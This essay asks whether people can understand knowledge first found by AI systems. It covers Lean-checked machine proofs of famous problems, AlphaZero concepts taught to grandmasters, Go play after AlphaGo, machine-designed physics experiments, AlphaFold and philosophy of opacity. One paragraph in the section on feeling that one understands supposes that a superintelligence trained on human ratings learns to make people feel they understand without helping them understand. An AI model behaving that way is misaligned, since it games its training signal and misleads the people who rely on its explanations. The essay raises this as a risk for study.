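The Navier–Stokes result is harder to place. The equations describe how fluids move, and another of the Clay Institute's problems is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth can ever break down. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* dates OpenAI's claim to have solved it to 8 September. The proof is also written in Lean, and Zador describes it as showing that a fluid pushed by an outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a specialist in fluid equations at New York University, announced a stronger solution. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s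 most famous problem* points out that the Riemann proof, released the same day, overshadowed it.

The prize rules are the same as for the Riemann hypothesis, so neither solution can have won the money yet. A stronger result within eleven weeks suggests that people were not simply baffled by OpenAI's proof. But the two solutions may use different methods, and Buckmaster worked with an AI expert and probably with an AI. People could not find the first proof by themselves, and it is unclear how well they can now follow it.

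OpenAI's October results came in 722 manuscripts. Experts found some impressive, while others contained errors or were unreadable. The Next Web reported that they included a proof of part of the Hodge conjecture, which is also on the Clay Institute's list. Roughly, the conjecture is that certain features of a shape defined by polynomial equations always come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by such equations. OpenAI's proof covers a special family of shapes called CM abelian varieties.

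Dongryul Kim, a number theorist who works with Caraiani in London, found that one of OpenAI's proofs, apparently this one, bore directly on his research. It simplified his work but did not make clear why the result was true. He told the Financial Times that it was good, in a purely mathematical sense, to have the problem solved, but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof yet.

Kim's remark is one person's impression, and someone he has not met may understand the proof. If he is right, the proof belongs at the second degree, along with the Riemann proof. It could also be less certain than the Riemann proof, since OpenAI warned that manuscripts without a Lean proof might contain errors. If no kernel has checked a proof and nobody understands it, there is little reason to believe the theorem. The Riemann proof is unusual because it was checked so thoroughly that the failure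 to understand it hardly affects anyone's confidence in it.

### Whether people are catching up

The Riemann proof lost more than 99 per cent of its length in five days, and a week later Holtz had a six-page account of one essential step. Mathematicians took two decades to cut the four-colour proof from nearly 1,500 arrangements to 633, and it still needs a computer. Claude seems to have written 17 million lines because it had no reason to be brief, not because the ideas needed so much space. On this evidence, we can infer very little from the initial length of a machine's proof about whether people will be able to understand it.

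But machines did most of the work at every stage. Claude helped find the proof, wrote the code and then wrote both shorter versions. Rubinstein used models from three companies to write his account, and Holtz wrote hers with help from ChatGPT. An outside competitor of Sernau's said in a comment that he had used an OpenAI model on a 100-dollar subscription to write about 70 per cent of his own short version, in 35,000 lines, by the time Anthropic's appeared. Without machines to shorten and explain the proof, mathematicians would probably still have only 17 million lines with almost no comments.

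Both descriptions are accurate, and they can be reconciled. A student who learns calculus from a textbook understands it without having discovered it or written the book. Similarly, a mathematician who learns the Riemann proof from Claude's account can understand it as well as if a colleague had written the account, even though a machine found and shortened the proof.

The machines' role in explaining proofs is a bigger worry, because the kernel checks only the code, not the documents people will learn from. If an AI describes a step wrongly in a 1,155-page account, the theorem is still true and every checker still accepts the proof, so nothing alerts the reader. She may come away with a satisfying but wrong account of how the proof works. Her best protection is to compare the document with the code, but that takes some of the understanding she is trying to acquire.

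Extending a method to new cases is a better sign of understanding than producing a shorter proof. People apparently extended the unit-distance method within a week. On 29 November, Axiom Math, which develops AI for mathematics, announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider family of functions. Its Lean code compiles but assumes three theorems from the literature, and someone still has to check that the code states them correctly. Even if the extension holds up, it may show only that another machine can use the method.

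It is much too early to conclude that people cannot understand the Riemann proof. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and specialists needed about three years to work through it, although he had written it for them and it was only about 70 pages long. For most of that time, they did not know whether it was correct. Mathematicians studying the Riemann proof already know that it is correct, and they can ask a machine about any step. If they still could not explain it after several years with that much help, there would be much stronger evidence that people cannot understand it than there was after two weeks.

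## Whether machine concepts can be taught to people

A machine that learns from human writing picks up human concepts, but AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess without any human games to copy. It played against itself until it was stronger than any person, and some of the ideas behind its play may be new to human players. If people can learn those ideas, then at least some of what machines discover first is within human understanding.

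### Two kinds of opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly those that bear on whether and why its result is right. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature prevents her from ever knowing them all.

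A colleague's spreadsheet is opaque to an accountant only until she goes through its formulas. A language model performs 200 billion operations per token, and if all of them are relevant, they are essentially opaque, because nobody lives long enough to go through them. Essential opacity resembles cognitive closure, but a short life or a small memory is enough to cause it.

Whether a network is essentially opaque depends largely on which of its elements are relevant. It might have a few hundred patterns that matter and billions of details that don't, so we can't tell whether it is essentially opaque by counting its parameters.

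*Quo Vadis?* lists opacity among the shortcomings of current AI, but people often learn from processes that are opaque to them. Nobody, not even the grandmaster herself, can trace the events in a grandmaster's brain that lead to a move, yet she can teach her pupils much of what she knows. Similarly, people could learn the ideas behind AlphaZero's moves even if its calculations stayed opaque forever.

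### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The most direct attempt to teach people a machine's concepts comes from Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers treat a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, which they represent by a vector v. To find one, they take the continuation that AlphaZero chose and an inferior one that it considered, and solve this problem:

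minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the chosen and inferior continuations, respectively. The condition means that the chosen continuation has at least as much of the concept as the inferior one at every step. Minimizing ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, sets most of those entries to zero, which helps to leave out irrelevant information. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that AlphaZero's plan avoids, such as the loss of a piece.

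The researchers looked for concepts in positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas the program had learned late in its training. Many of the resulting vectors still represented something players already knew, or applied to only one position, so the researchers used two filters.

One filter tested whether another machine could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions and was then tested on others. For the concepts the researchers kept, it learned much faster than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

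The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and human games through the network, and kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the activations produced by AlphaZero's games than from those produced by human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in every 100 passed both filters.

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried to solve puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

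| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 per cent correct to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to a different square, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king, so the detour helps White even though it looks pointless. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster who studied this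 concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

These are small numbers. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain per concept was statistically significant, but describe the study as only a proof of concept.

A more serious problem is that the grandmasters may have learned something other than the concepts. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, they might just have looked harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level search for unobvious ideas anyway. That is reasonable, but a control group would have been better. The machine students had one, made up of students that trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions from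 AlphaZero's games.

We also can't infer from the results what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Many of the 97.6 per cent that failed the first filter were presumably useless or familiar, so failing it doesn't mean a concept is unteachable. But the filter kept only what a weaker machine could learn from a few examples, so it would also have thrown out ideas that are very hard to teach. The method would miss any concept that doesn't correspond to a single direction in the network, too. If AlphaZero has ideas that no human could learn, this experiment was unlikely to find them.

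Four grandmasters are enough to show that people can learn a concept, since only one of them has to learn it. But the grandmasters mostly showed that they could find AlphaZero's move in a new position. They liked the ideas and could discuss particular lines, but nobody has stated exactly what the concepts are, and Schut and colleagues admit that their descriptions may miss a good deal. The grandmasters passed part of the test for understanding by handling new cases, but they didn't have to explain the concept or find errors in someone else's account of it.

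### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players provide evidence on a much larger scale. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs followed by the end of 2017. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program called KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after the human's move and after its own. A human move that was as good as KataGo's scored 100, and one that left the player's chance of winning three percentage points lower than KataGo's move would have scored 97.

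The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the programs arrived, the first move to depart from a known sequence scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for who played it and when in the game. Afterwards, these new moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6, so most of the gap disappeared.

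Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues therefore removed the 40 per cent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and found a similar improvement in the rest. Play also improved after move 20, by which point 99 per cent of games had diverged from every recorded sequence, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. The professionals had very probably learned something they could apply to positions they had never seen.

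It is less clear what they learned. They might have grasped why certain moves are good, or they might have picked up better habits, such as favoring particular shapes on the board. KataGo also rated their moves, so a player who roughly copied the programs' style would score well without knowing why it worked. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the new moves caused the improvement. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, suggests that people make better decisions when they can observe an AI's reasoning. Similarly, the grandmasters in the chess experiment saw whole continuations, not just the best move.

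### Machine-designed detectors

Physicists have also had to make sense of machine designs that came with no explanation. LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves, sends laser light along two four-kilometre arms and measures changes in their length that are smaller than a proton. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a computer search for better arrangements of its lasers and mirrors. The researchers built a general template that produced different detectors depending on its settings, of which one of the smaller versions had up to 187. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, the search had found more than 50 designs that outperformed a planned successor to LIGO in simulations, even though the researchers had first tuned the successor's settings for each task.

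Adhikari says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the early designs were "really not comprehensible by people" and had no sense of symmetry. To make them clearer, the team first used software to remove parts that hardly affected the sensitivity, then replaced complicated arrangements with simpler ones that did the same job. For example, they replaced a short cavity that only shifted the phase of the light with a single mirror. They could then identify which parts turned a gravitational wave into a signal, which amplified the signal and which filtered it. Most of the designs they examined were unusual in using two lasers to feed the arms separately, whereas LIGO splits the light of one laser between them.

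The physicists also tested their explanations with what-if questions. In a design for observing supernovae, they set the mirrors' masses to infinity in the simulation, so that the light could no longer push the mirrors. By comparing the two versions, they found that the pushing made the signal about a thousand times stronger while adding only a little noise. They recognised this as a more general form of a known effect, the optical spring. In another design, meant for general use, a three-kilometre loop puzzled them for months. They decided that it probably relied on ideas for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried.

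Krenn and colleagues explain three of the designs in detail. For one, a detector for observing the aftermath of neutron-star mergers, they accepted half the sensitivity of the original to get a simpler version they could explain. Their account of the simpler detector is good, but it does not cover everything that made the machine's version better.

Something similar happened with a machine-designed experiment for entangling particles with no shared past. Quanta Magazine reports that Krenn was convinced the design must be wrong. His team then saw that it used an idea from a separate field, multiphoton interference, and confirmed by calculation that it would work. A group in Nanjing built it in 2024. In Scientific American, Krenn says his team could generalise a solution from an earlier program, MELVIN, as soon as they understood it. MELVIN's designs took days or weeks to understand, but people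 can read those of its successor almost at once. Some of the difficulty must therefore have come from the way MELVIN presented its designs rather than from the ideas in them.

These cases show that people can sometimes find an explanation when the machine cannot provide one. They are weaker evidence about concepts outside human science. The detector search combined familiar components and tested them in a simulator that people wrote from known physics, so it could not have relied on an effect that physicists had left out of it.

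### Whether capable minds converge on the same concepts

Teaching is much easier if pupil and teacher already divide up the world in similar ways. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, has argued that they probably will. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different minds will form roughly the same high-level concepts, because the way the world works makes those concepts useful. Only a few facts about the molecules in a box of gas, such as temperature and pressure, make a predictable difference far away or much later. Any mind, human or machine, that wants to predict what the gas will do should keep track of those few and ignore the rest.

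In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that neural networks with different tasks and training data are converging on a shared representation of reality. In one test, they gave pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then compared which items each model treated as most alike. Better language models agreed more closely with the vision models. But the highest agreement was only about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

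Language models learn from human writing, so the human concepts they share are weak evidence for convergence. AlphaZero is better evidence because it had never seen a human game and nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately read many human chess concepts from its network's activations. Many of these concepts became readable around the time its openings were developing fastest. Strong players seem to need some of the same concepts however they learn the game.

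The overlap is incomplete, though. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made changes to photographs that people could hardly see but that caused a network to mistake, for example, a dog for a cat. They labelled each altered photograph with the network's wrong answer and trained a new network on these photographs. To a person, most of the labels were wrong, yet the new network could recognise many objects in ordinary photographs. The changes must have contained real signs of cats and other things that networks can use but people don't notice.

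Different networks often pick up the same faint patterns, so machines may converge with one another but not with people. There is also some evidence that AlphaZero has concepts human players lack. Schut and colleagues estimated how many independent directions the network's activations covered, which they treat as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. In one late layer, AlphaZero's own games covered 8,269 directions and human games covered 7,857, about 5 per cent fewer. In two of the other layers they examined, the figures were equal or nearly equal.

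Even complete convergence among capable minds might not help people. If networks agree more as they become more capable, they may be moving towards concepts that a less capable mind has not reached, and a human brain cannot grow as a network can. Wentworth's argument has a similar gap. Temperature and pressure are enough for someone who wants to know whether a tyre will burst, but a mind with better measurements and more memory could make use of many more facts about the gas. The two hypotheses make it likely that people and machines will share many everyday concepts, but they give less reason to expect this of the newest and most demanding concepts, where a superintelligence would have the greatest advantage. Accurate prediction also does not show that two minds share a concept, since a model can predict well with the wrong laws.

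### New words for machine concepts

If people lack a machine's concept, they will probably lack a word for it too. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines need new shared words, each general enough to use in many contexts and precise enough to be informative. People already introduce words this way. For example, English-speaking chess players borrowed the German word "zugzwang" for a position in which a player would be fine if she could pass, but every legal move hurts her. A beginner can learn the word from a few examples and then notice such positions in her own games.

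Existing words may not be enough to teach people AlphaZero's concepts. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", but that description would fit many chess games. They also note that describing a new concept in ordinary language will make it resemble old ones, because the words already have meanings. They avoided this problem by teaching the concepts using only examples.

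Hewitt and colleagues tested their proposal on a language model by introducing two new words, one that let people control the length of its answers and another that made its answers more varied. Both tests worked, which shows that people can use a new word to tell a machine what they want. But people already have the concepts of length and variety. The experiments didn't attempt the harder task of teaching people a concept that only the machine has.

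In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and other colleagues asked models to describe in plain English what such new words meant to them. They checked each description by giving it to a model in place of the new word and seeing whether it had the same effect. Many descriptions made sense to people, but others included what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to the concept to people but still produce the intended behaviour.

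This check is valuable because it doesn't depend on whether the description sounds right. But it shows only that a description works on machines. The machine-only synonyms would pass and would teach a human reader nothing. Studying the internal states that a model can put into words is also of limited use, because human language already has at least a rough equivalent for those states. Success with them doesn't rule out many others that have no equivalent.

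A new word is useful only if people can learn to apply it. Suppose researchers find a pattern inside a model that predicts which alloys will crack, and call it "brell". They could measure how much brell each alloy has and write papers about it. But if they still needed the model to detect brell in a new alloy, they would have a name for something they could not recognise themselves.

### Feeling that one understands

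People taught by a machine may believe they have learned a concept when they haven't. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best-known experiments on how people overestimate their understanding in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked and rated themselves again. They also answered a test question, such as how a pilot makes a hovering helicopter fly forward. Their ratings fell as they discovered how little they could explain.

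People were much better at judging how well they knew the plots of films or procedures such as baking biscuits. They seem to overrate their grasp of explanations in particular. Rozenblit and Keil also found more overconfidence about devices with a high proportion of visible parts. People who can see the parts of a zip may mistake what is in front of them for what they know. A clear explanation on a screen could have the same effect, since it seems to make sense while the reader is looking at it.

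Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett applied this work to science in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They warn that scientists who rely on AI may think they understand the world more deeply than they do. Scientists may also believe that AI tools have no point of view, or that they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools. The paper bases its argument on existing research on how people think rather than a new experiment, so it gives good reasons to expect these mistakes but doesn't show how common they are.

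A superintelligence could make the problem worse without intending to deceive anyone. If its developers trained it to give explanations that people rate highly, it could learn to make people feel that they understand instead of helping them understand. People who feel that they understand often do, so the developers might not notice. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

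The study makes a pupil's own conviction weaker evidence that she has understood. If a machine is better than any human expert at changing minds, a scientist may leave its lesson sure of a theory because she has learned it, or only because the machine was persuasive. But the study concerns persuading people to donate, and it doesn't show that AI systems give people a false sense of understanding.

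### Testing whether a concept has got across

The best test uses cases in which the real concept and the pleasing simplification give different answers, and the pupil has to answer without the machine's help. In the chess experiment, the grandmasters might have learned only to prefer strange moves. To check this, experimenters could mix the puzzles with similar-looking positions in which the ordinary move is best. They could, for example, alter the bishop puzzle so that the advanced pawn no longer matters. A player who has understood the idea will then stop making the detour. If she makes it equally often whether or not it works, say in seven of 12 positions of each kind, she has learned only to prefer detours.

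Experimenters could also give one group the machine's account of its concept and another group an equally clear but false account, then ask everyone how well they understood it and test them on new cases. If both groups feel equally sure but the first does better on the test, the real account has taught something that confidence ratings alone would not have shown. If the first group does no better, the machine's account has produced only a feeling of understanding. People should probably retake the test some weeks later, without the explanation in front of them.

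A pupil could still do well on new cases without understanding the concept, as the Go professionals may have done. The pupil should therefore also have to say what would change the answer, and find mistakes planted in an account of the concept. Krenn's group did something close to this when they switched off the light's push on the mirrors and worked out what it had contributed. The physicists also showed a good sign of understanding when they generalised MELVIN's solution to problems that the program had not solved for them.

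A simplified account can pass these tests, as the picture of gas molecules with no size does for students. That picture counts as understanding partly because physicists can tell students that it fails when the gas is dense enough for the molecules' size to matter. There may be no human who can give that warning about a machine's concept, so people would have to ask the machine where the concept fails and then test cases on both sides of that limit. For the neutron-star detector, the physicists could measure what they lost by simplifying the design, because they could run both versions through the same simulator.

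## Using knowledge that nobody understands

Popper (1968) argues in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* that a book can contain knowledge that nobody has ever had. His example is a set of logarithm tables that a computer calculates to 50 decimal places and prints. Libraries receive copies, but readers find them too cumbersome, and nobody ever looks at many of the figures. Popper still counts each figure as objective knowledge, by which he means theories, problems and arguments in themselves, whether or not anyone believes them.

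His one condition is that somebody must be able in principle to grasp what the book contains. That somebody doesn't have to be human, since he imagines visitors from space deciphering the tables after our species has died out. A theory that only a superintelligence could grasp would therefore count as objective knowledge.

People would not know such a theory in the ordinary sense, though, and one of Popper's thought experiments shows why that matters. Popper imagines a disaster that destroys all our machines and everyone's memory of how to make and use them. He thinks civilization could recover, after much suffering, if the libraries survived and people could still learn from them. But if the libraries contained only theories that no human could learn, the survivors could still follow a recipe or look up a number, but they would be little better off than if the books had burned.

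Scientists already use many results that they cannot check. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a 99-author physics paper that measured the lifetime of a type of short-lived particle. None of the authors could have done the whole experiment alone, and some would not have known how their colleagues got a particular number. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it.

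Relying on a machine differs from relying on a colleague. Somebody among the 99 could explain and defend each number, but nobody can do this for a machine's result that no person understands. A superintelligence might well understand the result itself, and people would then rely on it as a patient relies on a doctor. But other doctors can tell when a doctor's reasoning is bad, and no human profession could do the same for the machine, so people would have to judge it by its results.

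### Anaesthesia, lithium and steam

Doctors have often judged a treatment by its results alone. On 16 October 1846, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston while a surgeon operated on the man's neck. Surgeons in Europe were using ether within months, though nobody knew how it worked. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton each noticed that stronger anaesthetics dissolve better in oil, which suggested that they act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Most researchers now think the drugs act mainly on proteins in those membranes, but nobody can yet fully explain how they remove consciousness.

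Surgeons could manage without such an account because they could see whether a patient was asleep, and patients usually woke up. They were less able to prevent rare deaths. Chloroform, which came into use in 1847, killed perhaps one patient in 3,000, often without warning. Doctors argued for decades about whether it stopped the breathing or the heart, and some gave very little to be safe. In 1911 Goodman Levy, an English doctor, showed in cats that the heart could fail suddenly under light chloroform anaesthesia, so giving very little could also be fatal.

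Another rare danger is an inherited condition that makes some people's muscles overheat when they breathe certain anaesthetics. In the 1960s it killed most of the patients it affected. Researchers found that calcium was flooding the muscle cells, so they tried dantrolene, a drug that blocks the release of calcium, and most patients now survive.

Lithium has a similar history. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade began giving it to manic patients in 1948 and reported good results the next year. His reasoning was mostly wrong. He suspected that a poison in the patients' urine caused mania, and he had used a lithium salt in his experiments on guinea pigs because it dissolved easily. The animals became calm, possibly because the lithium made them ill.

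An effective dose of lithium is not far below a toxic one, and Cade's first patient died of lithium poisoning in 1950. Doctors made the drug much safer by measuring its level in patients' blood. They also learned that the kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium, so a patient who starts a low-salt diet can build up a dangerous level on her usual dose. Researchers still disagree about how lithium steadies people's moods, but using it safely depended less on knowing this than on knowing how it harms patients.

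Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump water out of a coal mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines only in 1824, and physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Newcomen did understand a good deal. He knew that condensing steam leaves a partial vacuum and that the pressure of the air then drives the piston. James Watt, who patented a separate condenser in 1769, saw that Newcomen's engine wasted heat by cooling its cylinder on every stroke. But neither man could have said how good an engine could possibly get. Thermodynamics gives the answer:

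maximum efficiency = 1 − (T_cold ÷ T_hot)

Here T_hot and T_cold are the temperatures of the steam and the condenser, measured from absolute zero. If the steam is at 100°C (373 K) and the condenser at 40°C (313 K), the engine can turn at most 16 per cent of its heat into work, however well engineers build it. Steam at 550°C (823 K) would raise the limit to 62 per cent. Engineers learned from the theory that they should use hotter steam, and that replacing steam with another vapour would not raise the limit. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory when he designed his engine in the 1890s.

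We should be careful about drawing encouragement from these cases, because people remember the discoveries that worked. Doctors also bled patients for about two thousand years and had a detailed theory of why it helped. In the 1830s Pierre Louis, a French doctor, compared groups of patients and found that bleeding did them little good. Doctors had kept using a useless treatment because they thought they understood it, and a simple count of results could have shown them much earlier that it didn't work.

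### The wheel experiment

In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people can improve a device without understanding it better. The device was a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide along it. The positions of the weights affected the wheel's speed in two ways. The wheel spun up more easily if the weights were close to the hub, and it got a better start if they put its centre of mass in the right place.

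The participants were French university students in chains of five. Each had five attempts to make the wheel faster and then answered ten questions about which of two wheels would reach the bottom first. Everyone except the first person in a chain could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth, against a maximum of about 154. The average score on the questions was 4.60 for the first person and 4.47 for the fifth.

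In another 14 chains, participants could also write down a theory for the next person. This made no noticeable difference to how fast the wheels improved. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, 18 got an irrelevant one and only six got one that mentioned both factors. Those whose inherited theory covered just one factor understood that factor better than people with no theory, but the other one worse. They had tried a narrower range of wheels, so they had less chance to learn about the other factor.

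In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak and colleagues argue that the questions were flawed because participants could answer "no difference", which was never correct. Someone who expected each of the three answers to be right equally often might have got about a third of the questions wrong for that reason alone. Osiurak's group built a copy of the wheel and wrote two new tests of 24 questions each, without that option. In their experiment, understanding rose as the wheels got faster.

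The objection is reasonable, because a test that lowers everyone's scores leaves less room for an improvement to show, and ten questions are few. But the second experiment doesn't show that people needed the extra understanding to improve the wheel. They may have gained it from seeing better wheels. Derex and his colleagues claimed only that improvement does not depend on better understanding, and they agreed that reasoning contributes to technology. Their participants didn't move the weights at random and seem to have had useful hunches about where to put them.

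Osiurak and Reynaud (2020) reply to other critics that their view does not belittle learning from others or assume that people understand technology perfectly. The two sides now seem to disagree mainly about how much learning from others and understanding each contribute. Natural selection shows that improvement is possible without any understanding, since it produced the eye by keeping small changes that worked. Both the wheel and the eye improved over many trials, in which one failure did very little harm.

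### Whether reliability is enough

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends the use of computer simulations that nobody can follow step by step. Durán and Formanek argue that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who gives the example of an espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but if a reliable machine made the cup, the next one will probably be good too.

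On Goldman's account, someone can be justified in trusting a reliable process without having any reason to think it reliable. Durán and Formanek ask for more. Researchers who rely on a check must be able to give reasons for trusting it, and they can draw on four sources:

1. Verification and validation. Verification tests whether a program correctly solves the equations that people gave it, and validation tests whether its results match the world closely enough for the intended use.
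2. Robustness analysis, which tests whether models built in different ways give the same result. For example, researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that followed individual people and one based on travel between areas.
3. The past successes and failures of similar methods.
4. Expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek think is rather weak by itself.

One faulty step can undermine a whole chain of checks. A simulation with good equations is still unreliable if it needs random numbers and the program that supplies them is faulty. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of reliable processes ends.

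Most of these sources are weaker for a neural network that has learned from data. Engineers can check that it does its arithmetic correctly, but nobody has written down equations that the result must satisfy. Two networks of different designs may also agree only because they learned from the same data. Messeri and Crockett warn in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that science will become more vulnerable to errors if a few methods come to dominate it. Experts are also less helpful when they don't understand what the network has found. The remaining sources, validation and the track record, both depend on cases that people have already tried. Mathematics is an exception, because a proof checker can test each new proof directly.

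Scientists may still have some control over such tools. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) disputes Humphreys' worry that machine learning pushes scientists out of science. He names two conditions for their control, tracking and tracing, which he draws from the philosophy of technology. In that field, a system usually meets the tracking condition if it responds to the right human reasons, and the tracing condition if at least one responsible person understands what it can do. A scientist might meet such conditions by knowing a network's abilities and limits, even if she couldn't explain any single result.

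What people use an opaque model for also matters. Philosophers separate the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which people establish whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake. People can accept the structure without understanding how the daydream produced it, because the evidence for it came from chemistry. Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that opaque models can lead scientists to well-justified breakthroughs in the same way.

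Suppose a network picks 100 possible antibiotics from ten million molecules, and chemists find that five of them kill bacteria. The evidence that those five work comes from the laboratory, so it doesn't matter that nobody knows how the network chose them. It would matter if a hospital used a network to decide which patients could safely take one of these drugs. The doctor would then be relying on the network's answer, and she would need good grounds for trusting it.

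Duede's distinction is useful, but an opaque model can mislead people even when they use it only for ideas. Nobody will test the millions of molecules that the network rejected, so if it regularly overlooks one type of antibiotic, the chemists may never find out. They could reduce this risk by testing a random sample of the rejects. People can also start treating a suggestion as a justification without deciding to. If each test takes a year and the network has been right about the last 50 molecules, they will be tempted to skip the test.

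### Where AlphaFold works and where it fails

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can spend months or years working out a single shape by experiment. AlphaFold learned from more than 150,000 shapes found this way, and it can now predict more than 200 million. Its developers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

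Walker points out in *The Death Of The Scientist* that AlphaFold gives a protein's final shape but not the physics behind it, the steps by which the chain folds, or the range of shapes the protein moves between. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* says AlphaFold replaces the step at which people would have come to understand something. A biologist who wants to know where a drug might attach to a protein can often do without that understanding. AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of the shape, so she knows where to be careful.

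Biologists can use AlphaFold to learn the shape of a protein that nobody has measured, if they have good grounds for trusting its predictions about that kind of protein. The philosopher Alessandra Buccella therefore goes too far in Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress* when she argues that AlphaFold provides no new knowledge on its own and only makes analysing existing information more efficient. But she is right that it could not have succeeded without the protein shapes people had already found. Following Emily Sullivan, she says that a model needs a strong link to established knowledge, and that the link is weaker where people know less.

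AlphaFold's failures fit that pattern. Walker notes that it works well for proteins made from the 20 or so amino acids that life on Earth uses, but that meteorites contain hundreds of others, and the additional data AlphaFold would need to handle those do not exist. AlphaFold also has trouble with some natural proteins that can switch between two folds. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) cites a paper reporting that AlphaFold 2, an earlier version, fails to predict this switching.

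Researchers can test whether such a program follows physics by altering a protein. Suppose a drug sits in a pocket of the protein because a few amino acids attract it. Researchers could replace those amino acids with others that repel the drug, then have the program predict where the drug will go. A program that follows physics should stop placing the drug in the pocket, while one that relies on the protein's resemblance to known examples may still place it there.

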